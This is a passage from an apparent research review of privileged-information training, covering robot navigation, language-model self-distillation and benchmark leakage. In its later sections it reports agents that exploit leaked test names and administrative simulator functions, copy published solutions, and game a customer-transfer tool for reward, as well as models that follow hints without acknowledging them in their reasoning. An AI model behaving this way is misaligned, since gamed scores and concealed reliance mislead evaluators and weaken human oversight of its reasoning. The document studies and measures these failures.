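Mammadov and colleagues also gave students the same information as their teachers. Plain cloning then succeeded every time in Corners, so most of the earlier failure came from the missing information rather than a weak learning method.

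Even when the teacher could no longer use its extra information, having one helped a student that had to work from camera images. In a room where an agent collects health boxes, RAIL's student reached 98%, compared with 78% for an agent that learned from images and reward alone. The teacher learned from a short list of positions, which is easier than learning from pixels. In Corners, the teacher gave no such advantage, since an agent that learned from reward using only the student's observations also succeeded every time. RAIL requires matching observations from teacher and student at every moment, and it does not guarantee that the encoders have removed all the private information.

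### Navigation without a position sensor

In PointGoal navigation, the policy itself receives the measurement. A robot in an unfamiliar simulated building has to go to a point given relative to its start, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west, and then signal that it has arrived. Early versions of the task included a "GPS+Compass" sensor, which reported the robot's exact position and heading at every step, so the robot could work out the remaining direction and distance. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, point out that this made recognising the goal trivial.

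The Habitat Challenge, an annual competition for this task, dropped the sensor in 2020 because such precise readings are generally unavailable indoors. *OctoNav* (2025), a navigation benchmark, withholds continuous position readings for the same reason.

Losing the sensor sharply reduced the agents' success. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, report that agents with 99.6% success in the original task succeeded only 0.3% of the time without the sensor and with realistic noise in their cameras and movements. The noise was not the main problem. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, kept the noise but supplied the exact sensor, and their agent succeeded 99.8% of the time.

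These figures alone might suggest that the agents had learned to follow the sensor instead of seeking the target. A second measure, Soft-SPL, helps to test this by multiplying the share of the initial distance that the robot covers by the efficiency of its path. A robot that starts 8 metres away, moves straight towards the target and stops 2 metres short counts as a failure, but its Soft-SPL is 75%.

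Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021), in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, trained a baseline agent without the sensor or any noise. Success required stopping within 0.36 metres of the target, and the agent succeeded in only 11.5% of episodes. But its Soft-SPL was 68.3%, and it stopped 1.99 metres from the target on average. The agent usually went towards the right place but couldn't detect when it had arrived.

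Other agents failed more completely. In the 2020 challenge, a standard agent with 0.3% success had a Soft-SPL of 3.8% and finished 6.93 metres from the target on average. It made so little progress that we can infer almost nothing about its goal from its behaviour.

### Giving the policy a substitute

In visual odometry, a network compares two successive camera images to estimate how far a robot has moved and turned. Adding up these estimates gives the robot's current position, although the errors add up too.

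Partsey and colleagues trained a navigation policy with the exact sensor, then replaced the sensor's readings with odometry estimates without retraining the policy. It succeeded in 94% of episodes in the challenge, compared with the previous best published result of 71.7% from Zhao and colleagues. Much of the improvement came from better odometry. Increasing the odometry training data from 500,000 to 5 million image pairs added about 16 percentage points on the validation buildings.

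The policy's parameters did not change with the replacement, so its success did not depend on learning a new goal. It could already navigate to the target and only needed a good enough estimate of where it was.

Grande and colleagues tried treating the sensor as temporary. During training, the reading reached the policy through a noisy code $Z$, and the agent paid a penalty for the information in that code:

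$$J = J_{\text{reward}} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Z)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\big].$$

The second term measures how much the code differs from pure noise, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. At deployment, the policy received pure noise in place of the code. The agent relied on the sensor less and less as training went on, even though $\beta$ stayed the same.

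The penalty for using the sensor had to be high from the start. When it was too low, the agent overused the sensor and failed without it. When the researchers raised the penalty gradually, the policy could not adapt to the final level. Expert dropout in GoalCycle3D also made help unreliable during training, but it removed the help at random instead of penalizing the agent for using it.

The full method raised success from 11.5% to 75.1% without noise, and from 3.9% to 26.7% with noise. Most of this improvement came not from the penalised input but from training the network to predict the sensor's readings from camera images. The actual readings served as the correct answers, so this training taught the agent to work out its own position. With noise, removing the penalised input but keeping the prediction training reduced SPL, which combines success with path efficiency, only from 19.9% to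 16.6%.

The next table collects the success rates under realistic noise.

| Agent | Validation buildings | Challenge test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sensor (Partsey and colleagues) | 99.8% | – |
| Trained without the sensor (Grande and colleagues) | 3.9% | – |
| Standard agent without the sensor (Zhao and colleagues) | – | 0.3% |
| Temporary sensor and prediction exercises (Grande and colleagues) | 26.7% | 16.3% |
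| Odometry, 2021 (Zhao and colleagues) | – | 71.7% |
| Odometry, 2022 (Partsey and colleagues) | 96% | 94% |

The 94% result is the most recent. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) explains that the challenge ended because the task was considered solved. An agent with a perfect sensor could reach at most 99% success and an SPL of 76%, and Partsey and colleagues had reached an SPL of 74%.

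### Lost information and wrong goals

The robot could replace its position sensor because its camera images contained most of the same information. The student in front of the poisoned doors has no substitute, because nothing it sees depends on which door hides the 2 points, and opening a door to find out ends the episode. Corners is an intermediate case, where the agent's first observation contains no information about the target, but the agent can find it by searching.

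The remedy therefore depends on whether the agent can get the hint's information another way. If its other observations already contain the information, better perception can replace the hint. If the agent can obtain the information by acting, it needs to learn to search, which a teacher that already has the information won't demonstrate. If the agent can't obtain the information, it needs a policy that works without it, such as entering the code for door 1.

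The difference also affects how to interpret a removal test. In the four-room example, an agent that fails without the arrow may never have learned to look for the object. The navigation robot failed without its sensor because it could no longer determine its position, and the same policy succeeded with a good substitute for the sensor. So a drop in success after removal is weak evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal until the tester has checked whether the agent can still locate the right one.

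A conflict test in PointGoal navigation would also fail to show which goal the robot learned. The target is only a pair of coordinates with no visible marker, so even a robot with the intended goal would go to the wrong place if its position reading were wrong.

Object search is more informative because the robot can see what it is looking for. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) gave a robot a measurement of how much of its view the target object filled. They calculated it from a labelled version of the camera image. The labels were exact during training, but another network predicted them when the robot was in use. An agent trained with this measurement succeeded in 34.4% of episodes, compared with 20.3% for one trained without it.

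Label quality changed which agent performed better. On a sample of 300 episodes with exact labels, an agent that could tilt its camera succeeded 58.0% of the time, and one that could only look straight ahead succeeded 43.3% of the time. With predicted labels, the tilting agent's success rate fell to 30.8% and the other's to 34.4%. The tilting agent had learned to spend most of its time looking at the floor, possibly because the view was simpler, and the predicted labels were especially poor there.

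Ye and colleagues also examined how the tilting agent failed when it had exact labels. In some episodes it approached the target object and then walked past it. They suggest that a reward for visiting new places, added to encourage exploration, may have caused this. Because the agent had correct labels in these episodes, a competing goal is a more likely explanation than a lost ability to locate the object.

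## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

In the poisoned doors example, the teacher had information that its student could not get. Developers of language models now set up the same situation on purpose, using one model as both teacher and student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a training method called on-policy self-distillation, which two research groups proposed independently in early 2026. The student receives a problem, usually in mathematics, and writes a solution. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also receives the answer or a worked solution, and it scores the student's text piece by piece.

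Self-distillation is attractive because the alternatives have drawbacks. A model that imitates written solutions trains on text it would not have written itself, so it can go wrong when it has to continue from its own words. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own text, but it usually gives a single reward at the end of a response that may be thousands of words long. A larger model could score every word, but the developer would have to run it. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that has been shown the answer, so the developer doesn't need a larger one.

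Self-distillation also takes little compute. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 50 steps. Self-distillation took 0.66 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 114, and the two reached similar scores. Both methods lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model, self-distillation by more.

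### One training step

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one.

1. The student receives the problem $x$ and writes a response $y$. The original method stops it after 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives $x$, a reference $r$ such as a worked solution, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It then reads the student's response and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. It writes nothing.
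3. The algorithm adjusts the student's parameters so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's. The teacher does not change.

The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{a\in V} q_t(a)\,\log\frac{q_t(a)}{p_t(a)},$$

$$p_t(a) = \pi_\theta(a\mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t(a) = \pi_{\theta_0}(a\mid x, r, y_{<t}).$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. The student gives token $a$ the probability $p_t(a)$ and the teacher gives it $q_t(a)$. The student's current parameters are $\theta$. The teacher keeps $\theta_0$, the student's parameters from before training. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the last section. It is zero when teacher and student agree, and large when the student gives a low probability to tokens the teacher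 favours.

In practice, the original method caps each token's term at 0.05 so that no single token dominates. A token exceeds the cap only if the teacher gives it a considerably higher probability than the student does. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) shows that once a token exceeds the cap, the loss pushes the student's score for it down instead of up. In the paper's measurements, the cap removed at least 94% of the sum of the positive terms.

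After training, the student has to solve new problems without any reference, so the usual evaluation is already a removal test. The benchmark scores below come from such tests.

### The part of the loss that no student can remove

The teacher's choices depend on a reference that the student cannot see. Let $z$ be what the student does see, namely the problem and the response so far. Let $R$ be the reference and $A$ a token drawn from the teacher's probabilities. As at the poisoned doors, the student that imitates best gives the teacher's probabilities averaged over every reference that is compatible with $z$. Hossain and colleagues prove that the loss left over at that point is

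$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid z,R)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big)\Big] = I(A;R\mid Z=z).$$

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the teacher's token would reveal about the reference to someone who already knew the problem and the response so far. It is zero only if the hidden reference does not affect which token the teacher chooses.

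Take an invented case in which the next step could be algebra or geometry, and half of the compatible references use each. The teacher gives 90% to whichever its own reference uses. The best the student can do is 50% for each, and its loss is then

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

The student also ends up less certain than its teacher, and Hossain and colleagues prove that this holds on average in general.

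The leftover loss is the same whatever the student does, so it does not push the student in any direction. Training can still go wrong if the average is itself a bad policy, as it was for the doors, or if the student finds a way to tell which reference the teacher has. Each training problem comes with one fixed reference, so the problem's wording is enough to identify it. A student that meets the same problems often enough could memorise the answer to each, and the supposedly irreducible loss would then fall. It would also fall if the student became good enough at mathematics to work out the solutions. Because both lower the training loss, testing the student on new problems is a way to tell which has happened.

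The theorem therefore applies only where the reference contains something the student cannot infer from the problem, a limit that Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes the uncapped loss, which developers don't use. Finally, the theorem is about matching the teacher, and a student can fail to do that and still solve problems well.

### How much the teacher gains from the reference

Hossain and colleagues measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off the student's attempts at points between 10% and 90% of their length and having the untrained model finish them, sometimes with a reference. The table shows how often the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, reached the right answer.

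| Extra text | Attempts that had failed | Attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |
| None (the student) | 37% | 95% |

The informed model had a large advantage on failed attempts and almost none on successful ones. An unrelated solution did not help, so the advantage came from what the reference contained. Much of that advantage may have been copying, since the bare answer was enough for 61%. The gap on failed attempts was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter version, 67% against 50%.

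In ordinary training, only 28% of the smaller model's attempts reached a correct answer, and 62% hit the length limit first. So most of the training happens on attempts where the teacher's guidance depends most on information that only the teacher has.

This confirms the premise of the leakage argument, but it doesn't show that the student learns anything harmful. The evidence from training is mixed. As training went on, the student became less certain, as the theorem predicts, and agreed with its teacher less often, but the cap on the loss could have caused both changes. The divergence between teacher and student was also smaller on failed attempts (0.181) than on successful ones (0.274), although the reference mattered more on the failed ones. In the smaller model, only 30% of the divergence came from the content of the reference, so most of what the student was learning to match had nothing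 to do with the solution. The largest part, 55%, came from a formatting template that switches the teacher into a mode where it reasons at length before answering.

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence of leakage. One model trained in this way appealed to a "reference solution" while working on a problem that came without one. Zhang counted such shortcuts, in which a model jumps to something it has not derived, at 21 points during training on mathematics. The average count was about 13 and the last was 23, so the shortcuts seem to have become more common towards the end. Training with the full reference was still well worth doing, because it raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, chemistry and medicine from 58.2 to 67.9.

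### Answer, solution or someone else's solution

If the student benefits from what the reference reveals, a fuller reference should help more and an irrelevant one should not help. Two groups tested this in 2026, and both first had to deal with the formatting problem. Qwen3 can answer directly or "think" first, and the original method paired a thinking teacher with a student that answered directly.

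Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with that pairing and tested them in thinking mode. The average score rose from 53.5 to 56.2, and it still rose to 55.4 when the teacher received no reference. So about 70% of the gain did not depend on the reference and probably came from the difference in mode. When teacher and student both used thinking mode, the score fell to 50.7.

They then kept the modes the same and varied the reference across five models. The table gives the change in average score on four mathematics competitions, for two limits on the length of the student's training responses.

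| Teacher's reference | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Differences of a point or two mean little on tests like these. Robert and Qader point out that a competition of this kind may have only thirty problems, and that the same model's score can vary by up to fifteen points between random seeds. The poor result for the bare answer is harder to dismiss. It is also surprising, because in a separate measurement the bare answer changed the teacher's predictions least. The initial divergence was 0.016, compared with 0.054 for an unrelated solution and 0.108 for the full one. Evidently, training can do harm even when the teacher and student differ only slightly.

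Giving the teacher a wrong bare answer had a similar effect to giving it the right one. On problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 34.0 to 39.9 when its teacher had the right answers and to 42.2 when it had wrong ones produced by a fixed rule. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from another family, fell from 63.5 to 57.4 with right answers and to 58.9 with wrong ones. If students were mainly learning the answers from their teachers, the wrong answers should have led to much lower scores.

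In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six references for each of 5,319 problems. All six gave the same answer but ranged from the answer alone to a complete record of the reasoning, which averaged nearly 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept the thinking teacher and the direct-answering student, and added a control whose teacher had no reference. These are the gains for Qwen3-1.7B on unseen problems.

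| Teacher's reference | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 |
| Correct answer | 2.41 |
| Polished solution | 3.10 |
| Complete reasoning | 2.38 |

More information did not steadily produce more learning. The polished solution's lead of 1.30 points over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Relevance seemed to matter, because in a single training run, replacing the polished solution with one of the same length for another problem lowered the score by about two points. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, the complete reasoning had added two points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model.

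The reference may add so little because Qwen3 already had most of the ability it needed. The largest gains came on problems that, before this training, the model never solved when answering directly but solved 62% of the time when it could think first. Training seems to have made that ability easier to use.

### When the reference contains a rule

References matter much more when they contain something the model does not already do. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) rewrote arithmetic and algebra problems in base nine, where 7 + 5 is written 13, without telling the student. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 91.4% of the ordinary problems correctly but only 13.5% of the rewritten ones. The researchers removed every problem for which ordinary decimal arithmetic would have given an acceptable answer, so a higher score is good evidence that the model has learned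 the base-nine convention.

The answer changes from problem to problem, but the worked solutions all use the same base-nine arithmetic. Like the code for door 1, the arithmetic is hidden from the student but never changes, so the student can learn it by imitation.

The original method, in which the student writes the responses, raised accuracy by up to 34 points, compared with up to 51 when the teacher wrote them with access to the reference. In a second task, every compass direction secretly meant the direction 90 degrees clockwise from it. Under the same loss, accuracy there rose by 26 points with student-written responses and 88 with teacher-written ones. Zuin and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the student's own responses stay close to its earlier behavior and seldom reach the places where the new rule is needed.

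Training the model to directly imitate the worked solutions raised its base-nine score slightly more, by 59 points. But it lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by 7.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the best self-distilled version.

The teacher also worked better when it was updated during training. In one setting, the gain on base nine was 42 points larger when the teacher's parameters slowly followed those of the student, though scores on the general benchmarks were 0.6 points lower. A teacher that follows too quickly works less well than a fixed one because it also picks up the student's mistakes.

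### Why reasoning models lose

The worst results come from models that already reason at length. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues tested five such models and found that they lost up to 17% of their original score. The same references helped models tuned to follow instructions and answer more directly.

Kaur and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher that has seen the answer doesn't need to hesitate, so it gives lower probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to use these words less too, although it hasn't seen the answer and needs to reconsider. Privileged robot teachers cause a similar problem because they never demonstrate how to search.

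In Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang, Chow and their co-authors found that informed teachers discouraged words expressing hesitation in both short direct responses and long thinking ones, but only training on the long ones turned gains into losses. When the researchers left these words out of the loss, the students used them about as often as before and were no more accurate. So discouraging hesitation probably isn't the main cause of the damage.

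Performance fell more when the training responses were longer. Li and colleagues found that MiMo-7B-RL, another reasoning model, lost 0.3 points with responses of up to 256 tokens and 11.3 points with responses of up to 1,024. Some models had severe capability failures. A version of Qwen3-4B that had learned from written solutions dropped from 34.7 to 2.0 after self-distillation, and only 3% of its responses were still in the required format.

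A higher average score can also hide a drop in the range of problems a model can solve. Robert and Qader cite measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on familiar solutions but worse at finding unusual ones.

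### Remedies that have worked

Hossain and colleagues' remedy follows from their experiment with interrupted attempts. The student writes eight responses to each problem, and training uses only the shortest response with a correct final answer. As in ADVISOR, the student imitates the teacher only where it can plausibly follow. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a worked solution. The table shows gains over the untrained model on three mathematics competitions.

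| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-distillation | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| Successful attempts only | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

Reinforcement learning with the same answer checker gained at most 0.60 points, so the teacher's token-by-token scores helped. The advantage over ordinary self-distillation is less secure. When Hossain and colleagues trained a version of ordinary self-distillation on more problems for up to twice as many steps, it came within 0.1 points of their method at 4 billion parameters and about one point at 8 billion. The fading gains in the first row therefore partly reflect training settings. The remedy needs no written solutions, but at the smallest size the student had to write about sixteen times as much text.

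The remedy in Zhang's *Beyond Absolute Imitation* limits how much of the reference gets through. One teacher sees the first half of the solution without the answer, and a second teacher sees everything. The student's target is

$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}) - C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the student learns from the half-informed teacher alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ from the fully informed one. Intermediate values raised the average over the seven benchmarks to 70.3, compared with 67.9 for the full teacher, 65.2 for the half-informed one and 62.4 for imitating the solutions directly. The average number of shortcuts during training fell from about 13 to 7.5. The benefit in mathematics depends on the choice of $\lambda$, however. On one benchmark the full teacher's student scored 71.0,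 and a separate series of runs gave 71.6 with $\lambda = 0.6$ and 74.6 with $\lambda = 0.8$.

Another approach is to show the teacher a critique of the student's attempt instead of a solution. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the critique repeated the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution. The critique changed the teacher's predictions only where the student had gone wrong, while the solution changed them at every token.

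Robert and Qader propose a general rule, drawn partly from robotics, that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when working alone. The rule fits the base-nine task and the poisoned doors. It fits Li and colleagues' results less well, because no student could reconstruct the solution to an unrelated problem, yet that solution did less harm than the bare answer.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, let the teacher see everything but make it stay close to the student. Their models carry out tasks such as planning a trip or serving a shop's customers by calling software tools. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so the teacher sees only the actions that a stronger model took. A single set of parameters plays both roles, and the teacher's objective is

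$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{T}\,\|\,\pi^{S}\big).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $\pi^T$ and $\pi^S$ are the teacher's and the student's policies, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on the teacher for actions the student would be unlikely to take. The student learns from the teacher's attempts at the same time. RAIL, the robot method from the last section, keeps private information out of the teacher's policy, while this penalty only discourages the teacher from using it in ways the student could not follow.

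Without the hints, the resulting agents did better than agents that had first imitated the stronger model, including its full reasoning, and then been trained with reinforcement learning. They also improved on tool-using tasks they hadn't been trained on. The researchers had to remove one customer-service tool, which transferred the customer to a human, because models kept learning to exploit it for reward.

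## Language-model agents that respond to cue words and leaked labels

Training can teach language-model agents to base their decision to use a tool on an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions asked for facts the model could look up, and half were mathematics problems it could solve by running code. The researchers put a cue in every factual question and in none of the mathematics problems. One cue was a label that presented the question as an entry in a web index, another was the tag "REFERENCE", and a third was an instruction to write the final answer between two tags. None of these cues affects whether a question requires a search, but in training each appeared only where searching helped.

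Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, in a separate run for each cue, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then gave the agents mathematics problems with and without the cue. Some problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows how often the agents searched the web, which was not useful for either set.

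| Cue in training | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Before training, adding a cue changed these rates by less than half a percentage point, so the agents learned the habit in training. The habit did not always show in accuracy. With the web index label, the agent searched in 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was still 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. An agent can run an unnecessary search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The answer tags lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

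### How reliable the cue had to be

Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the training questions with the answer tags were factual. At 80%, for example, one in five was a mathematics problem.

| Cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
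| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared when the cue held less than 80% of the time. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in only 2% of levels made a clear difference, whereas here much of the habit remained even with 20% exceptions. This is probably because the exceptions penalized the agent so little. An agent that runs past a coin loses its reward, but an agent that searches needlessly loses nothing if its answer is still right. The experiment covered only one cue, with one training run at each percentage, so the threshold could easily be different elsewhere.

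The reverse experiment produced no comparable shortcut. It put cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, in the mathematics problems. Agents trained with these cues did not run noticeably more Python on factual questions than agents trained without cues. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to competence. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If the agent never learned to earn more reward by running Python, it had little reason to associate the cue with running it.

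The researchers swapped the cues because the programming cues might have been weaker. Programming cues in the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though they predicted factual questions as perfectly as the web index label had. Search cues in the mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python use. The cue's meaning therefore mattered as well as its reliability, which may also help explain why Xie and Alanwar's robot ignored a coloured square that identified its task. The evidence about competence is weaker because it comes from one task the agent learned and one it didn't.

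To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. The agents then searched in at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and their accuracy held up. Designers can use this penalty without knowing the cue. However, the researchers report its effect only on mathematics, so the results don't show whether the agents still searched when they needed to.

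### Leaks in the test

A test can also reveal its answer through a cue that the agent never saw in training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, built a game to measure whether agents can discover hidden causes by experiment. The agent designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits a final design. Its score is the percentage of 1,000 drones of that design that survive.

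In one scenario, a drone's working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find it, so protecting the antenna means fewer drones survive. Most of the surviving drones have damaged antennas, which may lead an agent to protect the antenna by mistake. An agent can discover the true effect by varying the antenna's protection and comparing the results.

During early runs, the researchers noticed that some agents' final reports were suspiciously well informed. They traced this to the software interface that the agents used to play. When an agent requested the list of possible actions, the reply also contained the experiment's internal name. One agent inferred from the name "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" that the game contained a trap and that conditions would change before the final test, although it had collected no data that showed this.

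The leak affected 13 models, which repeated the hidden name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. In those trials, survival was 9 to 28 points higher than when the researchers removed the name, and 18.5 points higher on average. GLM-5.1 scored 94% with the name and 66% without it. Anyone who saw only the higher scores would have concluded that the agents were good at reasoning about hidden causes. In the main results, which the researchers collected after fixing the leak, the best of 30 models reached only 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieve 78–85%, depending on the scenario.

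GLM-5.1's 94% is higher than even the best designs should achieve, so the name probably doesn't explain its whole score. The count of affected trials may also be too low, because it leaves out trials where the agent used the name without repeating it.

Looking for leaks did not always help the agents. In a version of the game that gave them a command line, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often listed the simulator's functions and called administrative ones that returned the true settings. This used so many steps that many of its runs ended without a final design, and the researchers counted those runs as failures.

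### A leak in the order of the variables

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a leak that is harder to notice. The task was to write a method for causal discovery, which means working out from data which of many variables influence which others. The hard part is finding the direction of influence, because two variables that rise and fall together look much the same whichever is the cause.

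The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent's method used this order, considering only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones. If the third and seventh variables were connected, for instance, the third had to be the cause. This left only the ordinary statistical problem of finding which variables were connected, and the score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

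That score would have suggested that the agent had found a much better way to infer causes from data. Nothing in its code looked like cheating, since methods for causal discovery often make assumptions about structure. The researchers could spot the shortcut only by comparing the code with the program that generated the data. Shuffling the variables would remove the leak. Shao and colleagues constructed this case to test their auditing method, so it shows how much such a leak can matter but not how common such leaks are.

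Their method asks whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether it inflated the score. They measure the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. In the causal-discovery task, $G = 0.639 - 0.018 = 0.621$.

A shortcut can be available without affecting the score. In one programming task, the agent could read a folder containing the correct results, but it wrote a genuine solution and never used them. A score can also be wrong when the agent has not exploited anything. An agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter stopped after reading it, and the scoring program gave its empty submission full marks.

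The audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The highest rate of problems was in Frontier Science, a set of research tasks, where 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0%) had a misleading score. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper the task was based on and copied its solution. Most other benchmarks had far lower rates, and several had no problem runs. Shao and colleagues used a language model to classify the runs. When they compared its labels with human ones on 53 runs, 94% of the runs it flagged were real cases of copying, but it missed about a quarter of such cases.

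### Suggested answers in the prompt

Chen and colleagues could count the trials affected by CausalGame's leak because agents repeated the hidden name. Other researchers have measured how often models mention a hint that influenced them. They add a suggested answer to a question, check whether the model switches to that answer, and then check whether its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) mentions the suggestion.

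Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggestions could change models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer, so this was a conflict test. On average, a hint switched 20% to 45% of answers to the suggested one, depending on the model. The table shows how often the reasoning then acknowledged the hint.

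| Reason given for the suggested answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| It appears as the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency or authority. A sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

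DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed, almost twice the 2025 figure. This doesn't establish that the model became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies used different criteria for an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows how much the criteria matter by applying different classifiers to the same responses. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one classifier and seventh under another.

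People who read only a model's final answer would learn even less about the hint. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

### Hints that require work

Following a hint can be reasonable when a model can't answer the question without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) therefore used only questions that each model had answered correctly, without a hint, in at least two of four attempts. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints stated a wrong answer in the metadata, while complex hints gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, for working out a wrong answer.

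All 11 models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain. To measure unreported reliance, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always disclosed them.

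These results support the argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that if a model can use a hint only by working something out in writing, a person or program reading the reasoning has a chance to notice. But the experiment can't distinguish whether a model ignores a complex hint because it can't work it out or because it is less willing to follow a hint it has to reason about openly. The models also weren't instructed to hide anything.

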